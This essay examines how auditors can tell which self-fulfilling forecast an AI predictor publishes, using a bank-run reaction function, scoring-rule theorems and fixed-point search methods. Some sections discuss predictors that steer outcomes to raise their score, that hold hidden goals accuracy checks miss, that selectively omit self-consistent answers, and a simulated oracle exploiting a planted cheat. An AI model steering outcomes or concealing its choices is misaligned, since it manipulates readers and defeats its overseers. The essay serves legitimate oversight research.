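# Auditing how a predictor chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts

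## What is there to audit when a forecast changes what it forecasts?

A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it is about. For example, when a traffic app shows that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Other forecasts help to make themselves true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip and so shows it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. The long-standing concern about such forecasts is accuracy, since publishing a forecast changes the outcome. Another difficulty is that sometimes several different forecasts would each come true if published, so something has to determine which one is published.

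This question has become important in AI safety, where several groups propose to build systems that only predict. A predictor answers questions with probabilities or forecasts and takes no other action. These groups hope that a system that only reports its beliefs will not acquire the drive to reshape the world that makes goal-directed systems dangerous. But Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that when several answers would each be accurate if given, whatever rule picks among them has some control over events, and a capable system could learn to exploit that control. Auditing a predictor here means checking how it came to give one of those answers rather than another.

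### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers look at the figure when they decide whether to withdraw their money, so publication changes the probability. In the example it becomes

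f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The reaction function f maps the announced forecast to the probability that the event then has. If the newspaper prints 0.3, the three brackets are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6. Their product is 0.036, and 1.5 times that is 0.054, so the true probability is 0.3 − 0.054 = 0.246. The forecast is about five percentage points too high, though it may have been a fair estimate until printing it changed the probability. If the newspaper prints 0.1 instead, the first bracket is zero, so nothing is subtracted and f(0.1) = 0.1. Likewise, f(0.6) = 0.6 and f(0.9) = 0.9.

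| Announced answer p | Resulting probability f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 |

An answer p is a fixed point, or self-consistent, if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still right after everyone has read it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader who sees p learns little about the actual risk if p and f(p) can be far apart. They add that fixed points are not all one might care about, and that one would like a powerful predictor either not to consider its influence or to choose good fixed points over bad ones. The second option assumes that the predictor can have more than one fixed point to choose from.

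Heitzig thinks the newspaper could not avoid the loop by asking instead for the baseline, the probability of a run if it prints nothing. The baseline assumes that nobody reads the answer, and anyone who reads it knows that this is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the baseline doesn't describe their actual situation.

The three fixed points differ in how they behave under revision. Suppose the newspaper prints a figure, waits to see what probability results, prints that, and repeats. Starting from 0.5, it would print 0.476, then 0.446, then 0.410, and drift down to 0.1. Starting from 0.7, it would print 0.718, 0.738, 0.759, and climb to 0.9. The slope of f at a fixed point determines whether the point is stable, because each round of revision multiplies a small error by that slope. At 0.1 the slope is 0.40, so an error of 0.01 in the announcement shifts the probability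 by only 0.004. At 0.9 the slope is 0.64, so errors also shrink, but more slowly. Both points are stable. At 0.6 the slope is about 1.23, so errors grow and the point is unstable. Repeated revision from below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and from above it leads to 0.9. This instability matters only under repeated revision. If the newspaper prints once, and prints 0.61 instead of 0.6, the resulting probability is 0.612, which is too close to the printed figure for anyone to notice the difference.

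### When a self-consistent answer exists, and when there is only one

For a long time it was an open question whether any such answer exists. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it generally does not. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he held that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that invalidated it, and that this distinguished social forecasts from forecasts of natural events. Two formal replies appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) separated private predictions, which have no effect because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction of a price can still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which can create a bandwagon for the leader or sympathy for the underdog.

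Simon's argument can be shown on a square graph, with the announced probability p along the bottom and the resulting probability f(p) up the side, both running from 0 to 1. A dashed diagonal marks where the two are equal. The curve starts on the left edge, at the probability that follows an announcement of 0, which cannot be below the diagonal. It ends on the right edge, at the probability that follows an announcement of 1, which cannot be above the diagonal. If the curve is continuous, it must therefore touch the diagonal at least once, and at that point f(p) = p. The bank's curve starts at 0.081, ends at 0.946 and crosses the diagonal three times. For forecasts over more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

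The argument that a self-fulfilling forecast exists assumes that f is continuous. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example where it is not. Let the true probability be p + 0.01 for every announcement p up to 0.5, and p − 0.01 for every announcement above 0.5. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so no single announcement is right. A forecaster who tosses a coin between 0.5 and a figure just above it does get the average right, but that is a weaker achievement. Such jumps can occur when people act on a cut-off. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability is below a fixed level, and one can imagine a central bank that steps in as soon as a published risk passes some threshold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more general obstacle in models of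 whole economies under uncertainty. Unless the forecast is based on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even where the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Even when a self-fulfilling forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) notes that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the full reaction function, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast, and may never learn it.

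There can be only one self-consistent answer if the slope of f stays below 1 everywhere. If a and b were both fixed points, f would rise by exactly b − a between them, which is an average slope of 1. Oesterheld and colleagues use a stricter condition, a Lipschitz constant below 1, which also limits how steeply f may fall and, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, guarantees uniqueness for any number of outcomes. The bank's curve violates both conditions, since its slope peaks at about 1.25 near p = 0.53. Suppose instead that readers ignored the newspaper half the time, and that a run had probability 0.3 when they did. The new reaction function would be 0.15 + 0.5f(p), its slope would never exceed about 0.62, and there would be one self-consistent answer, at roughly 0.25, instead of three.

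So a predictor can choose among correct forecasts only if the crowd reacts strongly, and in the same direction as the forecast. Palacio-Vera draws a related distinction between "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits. A forecast of heavy traffic thins it out, so f slopes downward, and a continuous curve that slopes downward meets the diagonal exactly once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, who withdraw because they expect others to withdraw, and their expectations fulfil themselves. The theorems of 1954 guarantee such a crowd at least one correct forecast, but they give no way to choose when there are three.

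### Why a perfect record does not settle the matter

The usual test of a probability forecaster is calibration, which means that events given a probability of 0.1 should happen a tenth of the time. Suppose the depositors at a thousand banks all react as in the example. If a predictor announces a 0.1 probability of a run at each bank, about 100 banks will have runs. If it announces 0.9, about 900 will. Both predictors are perfectly calibrated and earn the same average score under the common scoring rules, although one produces nine times as many runs as the other. Comparing announcements with outcomes can't show which predictor is better, because each is exactly right about the outcomes its own announcements produced.

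Perdomo makes the same point about tests much stricter than calibration. A predictor can shape events so that outcomes behave as if they were drawn from its own forecasts, and an observer who sees only those outcomes could conclude that it predicts very well and has no influence on them.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that has to cut back on palliative radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and it reserves treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours because the model predicts they will live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital now withholds treatment from the people it would have helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.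 The model's ability to tell short survivors from long ones looks as good as before, or better. The paper's simulations with ordinary treatment effects also showed patients being harmed without any loss in this ability. This is evidence that accuracy checks can miss harm, but the example doesn't involve a choice among several self-consistent forecasts, since the hospital has one model and one cut-off, and the harm comes from the policy attached to them.

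In the same paper's setting, a model that is well calibrated both on the old records and after deployment has changed nothing and is useless for making decisions. So a mismatch with the old records can be a sign of influence. If runs were rare before the newspaper started printing its forecasts and common afterwards, an auditor can detect the influence by comparing the forecasts with the old records, provided that nothing else changed. This comparison won't explain why the newspaper printed 0.9 when 0.1 would have been equally correct.

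### Where the choice sits

It helps to separate two parts of the system. One is the predictor. The other is the deployment layer, the code outside the predictor that decides which answer to release. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build their design for a non-agentic AI around this separation, and call the outer code the Scaffold. Their condition for a released answer is

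q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

Here y is the event, x is the context of the question, and Q is the predictor's probability. The do( ) notation comes from the theory of causation and means that someone sets the released answer to q from outside, so the predictor works out the consequences of the announcement without treating it as evidence about what was already true. For example, if an outsider learns that a well-informed newspaper has printed 0.9, that is evidence that the bank was already in trouble, whereas setting the figure to 0.9 by hand changes only what happens next. The released value must equal the probability the predictor gives the event if that value is released.

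A hypothetical-announcement query asks that question about a value q that need never be released. A good predictor's answers for every q trace out f. The consistency condition is then the fixed-point equation with the predictor's estimate of f in place of f itself. This difference matters to an auditor because, if the estimate is wrong, an answer can satisfy the condition without being a fixed point of the true f.

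Bengio and colleagues say that several values may satisfy the condition, or none. They argue that this ambiguity does not affect the predictor, because each query about a hypothetical announcement has a single correct answer given the training data, just as f(0.3) is 0.246. A fixed point is needed only when the Scaffold has to release one number. Heitzig reads the design the same way. The argument seems right for a system built to that specification, and the design puts the choice among fixed points in code that people can read.

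Programmers can make a choice without noticing it, even in code that is easy to read. Suppose the deployment layer searches for a fixed point in the obvious way, by starting at some value, getting the predictor's estimate of what would follow, moving to that estimate, and repeating. The search ends at 0.1 if it starts at 0.5 and at 0.9 if it starts at 0.7, so a programmer who picks either starting value as a harmless default has also determined whether the bank will probably survive.

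A choice also remains when no fixed point exists. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scaffold could then release a value that comes closest to satisfying the fixed-point condition. In Perdomo's example with the jump, every announcement from 0 to 1 misses by exactly 0.01, so they all tie, and the resulting probability can be almost anything.

Many predictors don't divide the work this way. If the newspaper asks a trained model "how likely is a run?", it gets back one number. If that number is self-consistent, the model has already selected a fixed point, using weights that nobody can read as a rule. In both cases there is a selection rule, meaning whatever determines which fixed point is published, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

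An auditor needs to find out whether the answer came from a rule that ignores which outcome it brings about. The answer alone cannot settle this, because a search that happened to start at 0.5 gives 0.1, and so does a predictor that prefers solvent banks. Bengio and colleagues would let a written, audited rule favour the safer of two consistent answers, so the concern is a preference that nobody declared. The auditor also starts at a disadvantage, because in the setting of Oesterheld and colleagues the predictor has access to f and the person who consults it does not.

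Four methods could help. The auditor can try to list all the self-consistent answers, since an answer of 0.1 is hard to judge without knowing that 0.6 and 0.9 were also available. The operator can fix a selection rule before anyone asks the question, so that the auditor can check whether the released answer follows the rule. The auditor can also compare the answers of several independently trained predictors, because differences between them may reveal a choice that the evidence left open. Finally, the auditor can measure how far the announcement moves the outcome. One such measure is the steering range, the distance between the highest and lowest outcomes that a predictor can bring about while announcing only self-consistent answers, which is 0.8 for the bank.

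## What traces would a motivated choice leave?

An auditor cannot tell from an answer of 0.1 alone whether the predictor prefers banks to stay solvent. To detect such a preference, the auditor needs to compare explanations that lead to different announcements, and there are at least four. The predictor may maximise its expected score. Its developers may have refitted it to past outcomes so often that it settled at the nearest stable fixed point. It may pursue a hidden goal that favours some outcomes over others. Or its choice may be an accident of what it learned.

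### A predictor that maximises its expected score

Developers often train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, under which reporting the true probability gives the highest expected score, provided that the report does not affect the event. If the rule is strictly proper, every other report has a lower expected score. The quadratic score, for example, is twice the probability assigned to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities assigned to the two possible outcomes. A newspaper that prints a 0.6 probability of the run scores 1.2 − 0.52 = 0.68 if the run happens and 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28 if it doesn't.

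Once the report affects the event, correct answers no longer all score the same. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a predictor that picks the best-scoring fixed point never picks one that lies between others. For a yes-or-no event, the proof takes four steps.

1. Hold a report r fixed and let the true probability q vary. The expected score is q times the score for "yes" plus 1 − q times the score for "no", so its graph against q is a straight line.
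2. Let G(q) be the expected score of someone who honestly reports q. Because the rule is strictly proper, honesty beats the report r everywhere except at q = r, where the two reports are the same. The curve G therefore touches the line at r and lies above it everywhere else.
3. Take three fixed points a < p < b and draw the line for the report p. A straight line cannot fall away on both sides of p, so at a or at b it is at least as high as it is at p.
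4. At that end, G is strictly above the line. Since the announced and true probabilities agree at a fixed point, G is the score the predictor expects there. So a or b scores higher than p.

At the bank, p is 0.6. Reporting 0.6 has an expected score of 0.52 if the true probability is 0.6 and 0.64 if it is 0.9, but an honest report of 0.9 would score 0.82 in the second case. With more than two outcomes, the same reasoning rules out every fixed point except those at the corners of the region that the fixed points span.

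This rules out 0.6 but leaves both 0.1 and 0.9, which each earn 0.82 because the quadratic score gives equal scores to forecasts of a likely run and a likely survival.

So far the predictor has had to announce a fixed point. If it is free to announce anything, it can usually do better. When the announcement is p and the true probability is q, the expected quadratic score works out as

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

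The first two terms are large when the outcome is nearly certain, whichever outcome it is. The last term penalizes inaccuracy. A predictor that can move q may therefore gain by giving up a little accuracy for a more certain outcome.

| Announced answer | Resulting probability of a run | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.820 |
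| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The best answer is 1, so a score-maximiser forecasts a run with certainty. The run then happens with probability 0.946, and the inaccuracy lowers its score by only 0.006. Under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the penalty for a forecast of 1 is unlimited if the bank survives. The best answer under that rule is about 0.97, and the run then has a probability of about 0.94.

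The bank is not an unusual case. In a second theorem, Oesterheld and colleagues draw the reaction function at random from a suitably smooth distribution and show that, with probability 1, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best-scoring answer. A tiny change in the announcement away from a fixed point adds almost no penalty for inaccuracy, because the penalty is squared, but it still shifts the outcome, which changes the score. The exceptions are points where f is flat or G is at its lowest, and a randomly drawn function almost never has a fixed point exactly there. The theorem doesn't cover answers of exactly 0 or 1, so it doesn't apply to the bank's best answer, which is 1, though that isn't a fixed point either.

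This gives an auditor something to measure. If a quadratic-score maximiser settles strictly between 0 and 1, setting the slope of its expected score to zero gives

p − f(p) = (p − 0.5) × f′(p)

where f′(p) is the slope of f. When f slopes upward, the announcement overshoots away from 0.5, and by more the steeper f is. At the small peak near 0.03 in the table, both sides come to about −0.05. A merely inexperienced forecaster also misses, but its misses have no reason to obey this equation.

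The gap between the announced probabilities and the resulting ones may be too small to detect. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear reaction functions with five outcomes, and found that the gap for the best-scoring announcement averaged 0.10 and was below 0.042 in a quarter of cases. For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows how steeply the resulting probability can change with the announced one can make the gap as small as desired by using an exponential scoring rule. However, the stakes under such a rule differ enormously from one part of the probability range to another, and no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

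Closing the gap does not remove the motive. Under the exponential rule, the predictor chooses the fixed point that makes the event coded as "1" most likely. The newspaper therefore prints roughly 0.9 if the programmers code a bank run as 1, but the predictor saves the bank if they code survival as 1.

### A predictor that only fits past outcomes

Ordinary training does not reward a model for moving the outcome. The developer records what happened, treats the record as fixed and nudges the model towards it. In programming terms there is a stop-gradient in front of the outcome: when the software works out which way to adjust p, it ignores the fact that the outcome would move too. For the quadratic score, the full slope of the expected score is

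4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2)f′(p)

The stop-gradient removes the second term, which is the reward for steering. The remaining gradient pushes p towards f(p) and is zero only at a fixed point. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, proves that small steps of this kind converge to a fixed point from nearby starting values if the slope of f there is below 1. At the bank, this training ends at the same two points as repeatedly revising the printed figure.

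The literature calls an answer performatively stable if it is the best reply to the outcomes it produces. Under a strictly proper score, the performatively stable answers are exactly the fixed points, so even the unstable fixed point at 0.6 is performatively stable.

An auditor can often look up the starting point. If 2% of the banks in the old records suffered runs, the first forecast is probably near 0.02, and retraining raises it to 0.1. Records from a crisis in which 70% of banks failed would lead to 0.9. If the predictor's early forecasts were below 0.6 and its answer is above it, or the reverse, retraining alone does not explain the answer.

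One complication is that the whole process may take place inside the predictor while it works on a single question. Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a game between a part that chooses the announcement and a part that works out what would follow from it. The game's only equilibria are fixed points, but the starting point is hidden in the computation and appears in no training log. Another complication is that developers can restore the reward for steering without changing the training code. If they train twenty predictors with a stop-gradient and keep the one that scores best in use, they have selected for steering. Oesterheld and colleagues give the similar example of an automated search over learning methods. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developers chose the model as well as how they trained it.

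Retraining can also reach the same result from any starting point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes that are the sum of a part independent of the model and a multiple β of the model's own prediction. Developers commonly add a penalty, of strength δ, on the squared size of predictions. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), so a large enough penalty makes the starting point irrelevant, however strong a positive feedback is. The result applies to linear reactions, which have at most one fixed point unless every prediction is one.

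The bank's curve has three self-fulfilling forecasts, but one can apply the same penalty to it. With δ = 0.3, retraining ends at a forecast of about 0.07 from every starting value, and the true probability of a run is then about 0.09. If the programmers had coded survival as the event, the penalty would shrink the forecast of survival instead, and retraining would end with an announced run probability of 0.94 and a true one of 0.92. The penalty removes the dependence on the starting value, but the result now depends on which outcome the programmers coded as 1.

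Retraining may also fail to settle. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss a case in which the event never happens if the forecast is above one half and always happens otherwise. Refitting then alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely, while the best-scoring forecast is exactly one half, which is wrong by one half every time. They prove that if the operator picks at random among the successive models of a no-regret algorithm (one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight), the mixture is performatively stable, however the population responds. In an audit, answers that flip from one release to the next suggest refitting, because a steady preference for one outcome would not produce them.

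### Both kinds of predictor in one simulation

A 2019 simulation tested four designs for a predictor, which it called an oracle. On each turn, the oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5. The simulation then draws a random number y, whose average and spread both depend on x, and the oracle's loss is the squared difference between x and y. The fixed point at −2 is unstable and has an expected loss of 1. The other, at 4, is stable but has an expected loss of 16, because outcomes there are much noisier. The programmer also added a "cheating" answer at 2.5, with a loss of zero, to represent hacking the set-up or tricking the humans.

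One oracle did not account for its own influence and announced the average of all outcomes so far. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 turns each, it ended at the high-loss fixed point of 4 in 69.3% of runs. In the other 30.7% it got stuck at −5, the edge of the permitted range, where the loss is 9. Since 70% of the range lies above the unstable point, one would expect about this split from random starting points alone. The oracle's loss was also lower in the early turns than after it had converged, which is hard to reconcile with any attempt to maximise a score.

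Two other oracles tried every permitted answer and kept the one with the lowest average loss. The one limited to 11 whole numbers chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in the rest, both with an expected loss of 1. The one with 101 values found the cheating answer and announced nothing else. It did not choose −2.5, which had the lowest loss of any honest answer (0.25) and was not a fixed point either. The fourth oracle learned only from turns on which nobody saw its answer, and it settled at 1, the average outcome on those turns.

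This is only one hand-built world, and the programmer had put in the cheat that the optimiser found. It still shows that an unstable fixed point can be informative, because the averaging oracle never settled at −2, while the optimiser with 11 options chose it half the time. That choice is consistent with the extreme-point theorem, since there were only two fixed points and neither lay between others.

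### Do predictors favour predictable worlds?

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) extend the worry from single forecasts to whole futures. They argue that a model that maximises accuracy, even one answer at a time, has an incentive to find a fixed point that is both stable and likely, so that hardly anything could change the outcome. They point out that live humans are harder to predict than dead ones, so highly predictable worlds are not generally good. If people refused to act on forecasts that look catastrophic, the model would gain by finding predictable futures that look good to its readers, so an attractive forecast is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

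Hubinger and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment, and they acknowledge that the argument depends on the model maximising accuracy in the first place. A model's own predictions never influenced the historical text it learned from, so training gave it no incentive either to account for that influence or to ignore it. The extreme-point theorem partly supports their argument, since the fixed point furthest from 0.5 scores best under a symmetric score, but an asymmetric score can favour a different one. If the fixed points were 0.02 and 0.6, for example, the exponential rule could favour 0.6, the less predictable of the two.

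The post *Predictors as Agents* originally made a similar case. Suppose Bob consults an AI about his colleague Alice. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she does denounce him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she does. The post argued that the AI would give whichever prediction was easier to get right. Its author has since withdrawn the argument. Suppose a model that generates predictions at random predicts A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and both predictions are self-fulfilling. The outcomes it learns from are also 70% A and 30% B. If B is easier to predict in detail, the model gets better at describing B, but this doesn't make it predict B more often. On the revised view, which is the hypothesis of accident or close to it, the learning process's bias towards simpler fixed points determines how often the model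 makes each prediction.

I think the correction is right, but it assumes that both prophecies fulfil themselves perfectly.

 

Suppose instead that announcing A makes A happen 99 times in 100, while announcing B always makes B happen, and that the developer refits the model to the observed frequencies after each round. A's share then shrinks by a hundredth of itself every round, from 70% to about 26% after 100 rounds and about 3% after 300. The model ends up announcing B, the more reliable prophecy, almost every time, even though nothing in it aims at predictability. So a predictor's drift towards predictable outcomes isn't enough for an auditor to conclude that it maximises its score.

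### What a single answer can reveal

A hidden goal is the hardest of the four explanations to identify, because it can favor any answer. Acting on it can also leave the predictor's score unchanged. A predictor with a goal of keeping banks solvent that outputs 0.1 gets the same score of 0.82 as one that outputs 0.9, so further training for accuracy puts no pressure on the preference. The explanations fit the possible answers for the bank as follows.

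| Answer | Maximising the quadratic score | Retraining without a penalty | Hidden goal | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Only if it must announce a fixed point | Yes, from a start below 0.6 | Yes, if it favours solvency | Possible |
| 0.6 | No | Only from a start at exactly 0.6 | Only if it favours an uncertain outcome | Possible |
| 0.9 | Only if it must announce a fixed point | Yes, from a start above 0.6 | Yes, if it favours runs | Possible |
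| 1 | Yes | No | Yes, if it favours runs | Possible |

An answer of 0.6 counts against both score-maximisation and retraining. An answer of 1 counts against retraining, but it doesn't show whether the predictor selects for a high score or for runs, since announcing 1 produces both. If the predictor has to announce a fixed point, an answer of 0.1 is compatible with all four explanations, even though it would probably worry people least.

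More answers of the same kind may add little evidence of a motive. Suppose a predictor with a goal of solvency always gives 0.1, and an accident leads to 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. One answer of 0.1 then doubles the odds of the goal relative to the accident. Ten such answers at ten similar banks would multiply the odds by 1,024 if the accidents were independent, but if they all come from one quirk in one model, the ten answers give little more evidence than one. Comparing independently trained predictors is one way to avoid this problem.

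An auditor can learn more from a better-chosen question than from repetition. Imagine a second bank with stable fixed points at 0.3 and 0.95, an unstable one at 0.6, and early forecasts of around 0.8. Retraining leads to 0.95. A score-maximiser restricted to fixed points also announces 0.95, which earns 0.905 under the quadratic score, against 0.58 for 0.3. If the predictor announces 0.3 instead, it scores about a third of a point less, and retraining doesn't explain the choice either. The remaining explanations are that the predictor aims to keep the bank solvent or that it reached 0.3 by accident. However, the auditor must already know where the fixed points are to find such a question.

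## How can all the self-consistent answers be listed?

An auditor can search for fixed points without publishing anything by asking the predictor how likely the event would be if a given probability p were announced. Each answer is the predictor's estimate of f(p). The gap f(p) − p is positive where the event would be more likely than announced, negative where it would be less likely, and zero at a fixed point. If f is continuous, there is at least one fixed point between any two values of p whose gaps have opposite signs.

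### Searching for sign changes

For a single probability, the search takes four steps.

1. Choose evenly spaced announcements between 0 and 1, ask for f(p) at each one, and subtract p to get the gap.
2. Find every pair of neighbouring announcements whose gaps have opposite signs. At least one fixed point lies between them.
3. Narrow each of these intervals by bisection: query the midpoint, keep the half in which the sign still changes, and repeat. Ten rounds shrink an interval of 0.1 to 0.0001.
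4. Estimate the slope of f at each fixed point from the queries on either side of it. The point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, and unstable if it is outside that range.

Ten queries to the newspaper's predictor about the bank give these values.

| Hypothetical announcement p | f(p) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.085 | +0.035 |
| 0.15 | 0.125 | −0.025 |
| 0.25 | 0.199 | −0.051 |
| 0.35 | 0.298 | −0.052 |
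| 0.45 | 0.415 | −0.035 |
| 0.55 | 0.538 | −0.012 |
| 0.65 | 0.660 | +0.010 |
| 0.75 | 0.772 | +0.022 |
| 0.85 | 0.864 | +0.014 |
| 0.95 | 0.928 | −0.022 |

The gap changes sign between 0.05 and 0.15, between 0.55 and 0.65, and between 0.85 and 0.95. By luck, the midpoint of each interval is the fixed point, so three more queries finish the search. The slopes estimated from neighbouring queries are within 0.01 of those calculated earlier, so the search classifies all three points correctly.

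The direction of the sign change largely indicates whether a fixed point is stable. Where the gap goes from negative to positive, f is rising faster than the diagonal, and the fixed point is unstable. Where it goes from positive to negative, the point is stable unless the slope of f is below −1. That could happen if drivers overreact to traffic forecasts, so that each revised forecast overshoots by more than the last.

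### Two shortcuts that miss fixed points

Without the grid, a predictor that revises its own answer until it stops changing will reach either 0.1 or 0.9, the stable points, and miss 0.6 unless it starts exactly there. Heitzig describes the same limitation in a procedure that starts from the baseline. That procedure may stay in the basin of attraction around its starting point and never find the self-fulfilling values elsewhere.

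An auditor who tries many starting values will find both stable points and can infer that, if f is continuous, another fixed point lies between them. The auditor can locate that point by subtracting the gap at each revision instead of adding it. Starting from 0.65, the announcement then moves to 0.640, 0.631, and on towards 0.6. But this reversed procedure moves away from 0.1 and 0.9, and the auditor can't tell from either version when the list is complete.

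The other shortcut is to ask the predictor which forecasts would come true if announced. The auditor can check any value on the list with one more query, but cannot check for omissions this way. For example, a predictor that prefers solvent banks could list only 0.1 and omit the other self-consistent forecasts, making it look as if it had no choice.

Even a predictor with no such preference may not know the answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), researchers asked language models to change an input just enough to flip their own prediction. This is similar to finding a self-consistent answer because the model must find an input at which its own output meets a condition. No model managed to both flip its prediction and keep the change minimal. Giving the models a six-step plan that told them to predict their own response to the changed input barely changed the overall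 results, and the self-predictions in their reasoning were often wrong.

Those were 2025 models doing classification, and a newer one could run the grid search on itself. The auditor would then want to see its queries as well as its list. A list from the predictor is still useful for suggesting more places to look.

### Ruling out further fixed points

A sign change between neighbouring gaps proves that a fixed point lies between them, but matching signs don't rule one out. If the auditor had queried only 0, 0.5 and 1, the gaps would have been +0.081, −0.024 and −0.054. The only sign change is between 0 and 0.5, so the auditor would have missed the fixed points at 0.6 and 0.9.

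To rule out such pairs, the auditor needs a limit on how fast the gap can change. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of p. From a query where the gap is g, one must then move at least |g|/L before the gap can reach zero. If the queries are a distance h apart, each one has to account for the stretch within h/2 of itself. There is no fixed point in that stretch if

|f(p) − p| > L × h/2

This is a completeness certificate for the part of the range where it holds.

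The same inequality underlies the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, which searches for the lowest value of a function. The lowest point the function could reach between two queries is where a line falling from the first at slope L meets a line rising to the second at the same slope (*Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii--Shubert Algorithm and Its Variants*, 2021). So if two neighbouring gaps have the same sign and their average size exceeds L × h/2, no self-consistent answer lies between them.

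At the bank, the gap changes fastest near p = 0, where L is 1.035. With ten queries the threshold is 0.052, and every gap in the table is smaller than that, though only just. So the ten queries found all the fixed points but certified no part of the range. With 100 queries, at 0.005, 0.015 and so on, the threshold is 0.0052, and 91 of the gaps exceed it. The other nine queries cover the stretches from 0.09 to 0.11, 0.58 to 0.62 and 0.88 to 0.91.

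A finer grid shrinks these three stretches but never removes them, because each contains a point where the gap is zero. The auditor can apply the earlier uniqueness argument to each stretch separately. If the slope of f stays above 1 or stays below 1 throughout a stretch, that stretch holds at most one fixed point.

An auditor who knows how strongly readers can amplify a forecast needs far fewer queries. Suppose f never rises more steeply than 1.25, so the gap never rises faster than 0.25 per unit. At 0.15 the gap is −0.025, so it needs a distance of at least 0.1 to reach zero, and there can be no self-consistent answer before the next query at 0.25. The same reasoning, applied to the rest of the table, rules out everything from 0.15 to about 0.597. Two more queries, at 0.661 and 0.78, rule out what remains outside the three sign-change intervals if the gap never falls faster than 1.04 per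 unit.

The auditor cannot get L from the queries, since f could have a narrow spike between two of them. The steepest change between neighbours in the table is 0.60 per unit, well below the true L of 1.035. *Derivative-Free Global Optimization Algorithms* (2019) lists heavy dependence on L among the main weaknesses of the Piyavskii–Shubert method, and notes that users normally set it very large to be safe, which here means many more queries. For the bank, the bound has to come from knowing how many depositors could change their minds because the newspaper printed 0.51 instead of 0.50. If some authority acts at a fixed cut-off, no bound holds.

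The auditor can avoid this problem if the system has only finitely many possible answers. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the deployment layer can release only multiples of 1/2^B, where B is a fixed number of bits. With 8 bits there are 255 possible answers between 0 and 1, and the auditor can ask about every one. A spike between two of them doesn't matter, because the system cannot announce a value there. However, none of the bank's fixed points is a multiple of 1/256. The closest multiple to 0.1 is about 0.1016, where the gap is −0.0009, so the auditor has to decide how large a gap to accept.

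### Near misses and missing fixed points

At the bank, the self-consistent answers are the announcements whose gap is no larger than the tolerance. The list depends on the tolerance more than one might expect.

| Tolerance | Announcements that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.098 to 0.102, 0.596 to 0.604, 0.897 to 0.903 |
| 0.01 | 0.084 to 0.118, 0.557 to 0.648, 0.868 to 0.925 |
| 0.023 | 0.066 to 0.145, 0.504 to 0.951 |
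| 0.055 | 0.027 to 1 |

At a tolerance of 0.01 there are still three separate groups. At 0.023 the upper two have merged, and a predictor could announce anything from 0.504 to 0.951 and make the probability of a run anything from about 0.48 to 0.93. Allowing errors of two percentage points gives the predictor more influence, because it can choose from a continuous range instead of three points.

A small miss doesn't show that a fixed point is close by, either. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the slope of f never exceeds S in absolute value, with S below 1, the distance from an announcement to the only fixed point is at most the miss divided by 1 − S. In one of their examples, f rises with slope 0.97 until it reaches its only fixed point at 0.8. An announcement of 0.1 leads to a probability of 0.121, so the miss is only 0.021, but the fixed point is 0.7 away. The bound gives the same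 distance, 0.021/0.03 = 0.7. As S approaches 1, the bound for a given miss grows until it no longer rules out any distance.

The sign test also misses a fixed point where the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it. If the bank's curve were about 0.0222 lower everywhere, the fixed points at 0.6 and 0.9 would merge into one at 0.767. The gap would be zero there and negative on both sides. Under repeated revision, forecasts slightly above this point would drift down to it, and forecasts slightly below would drift away.

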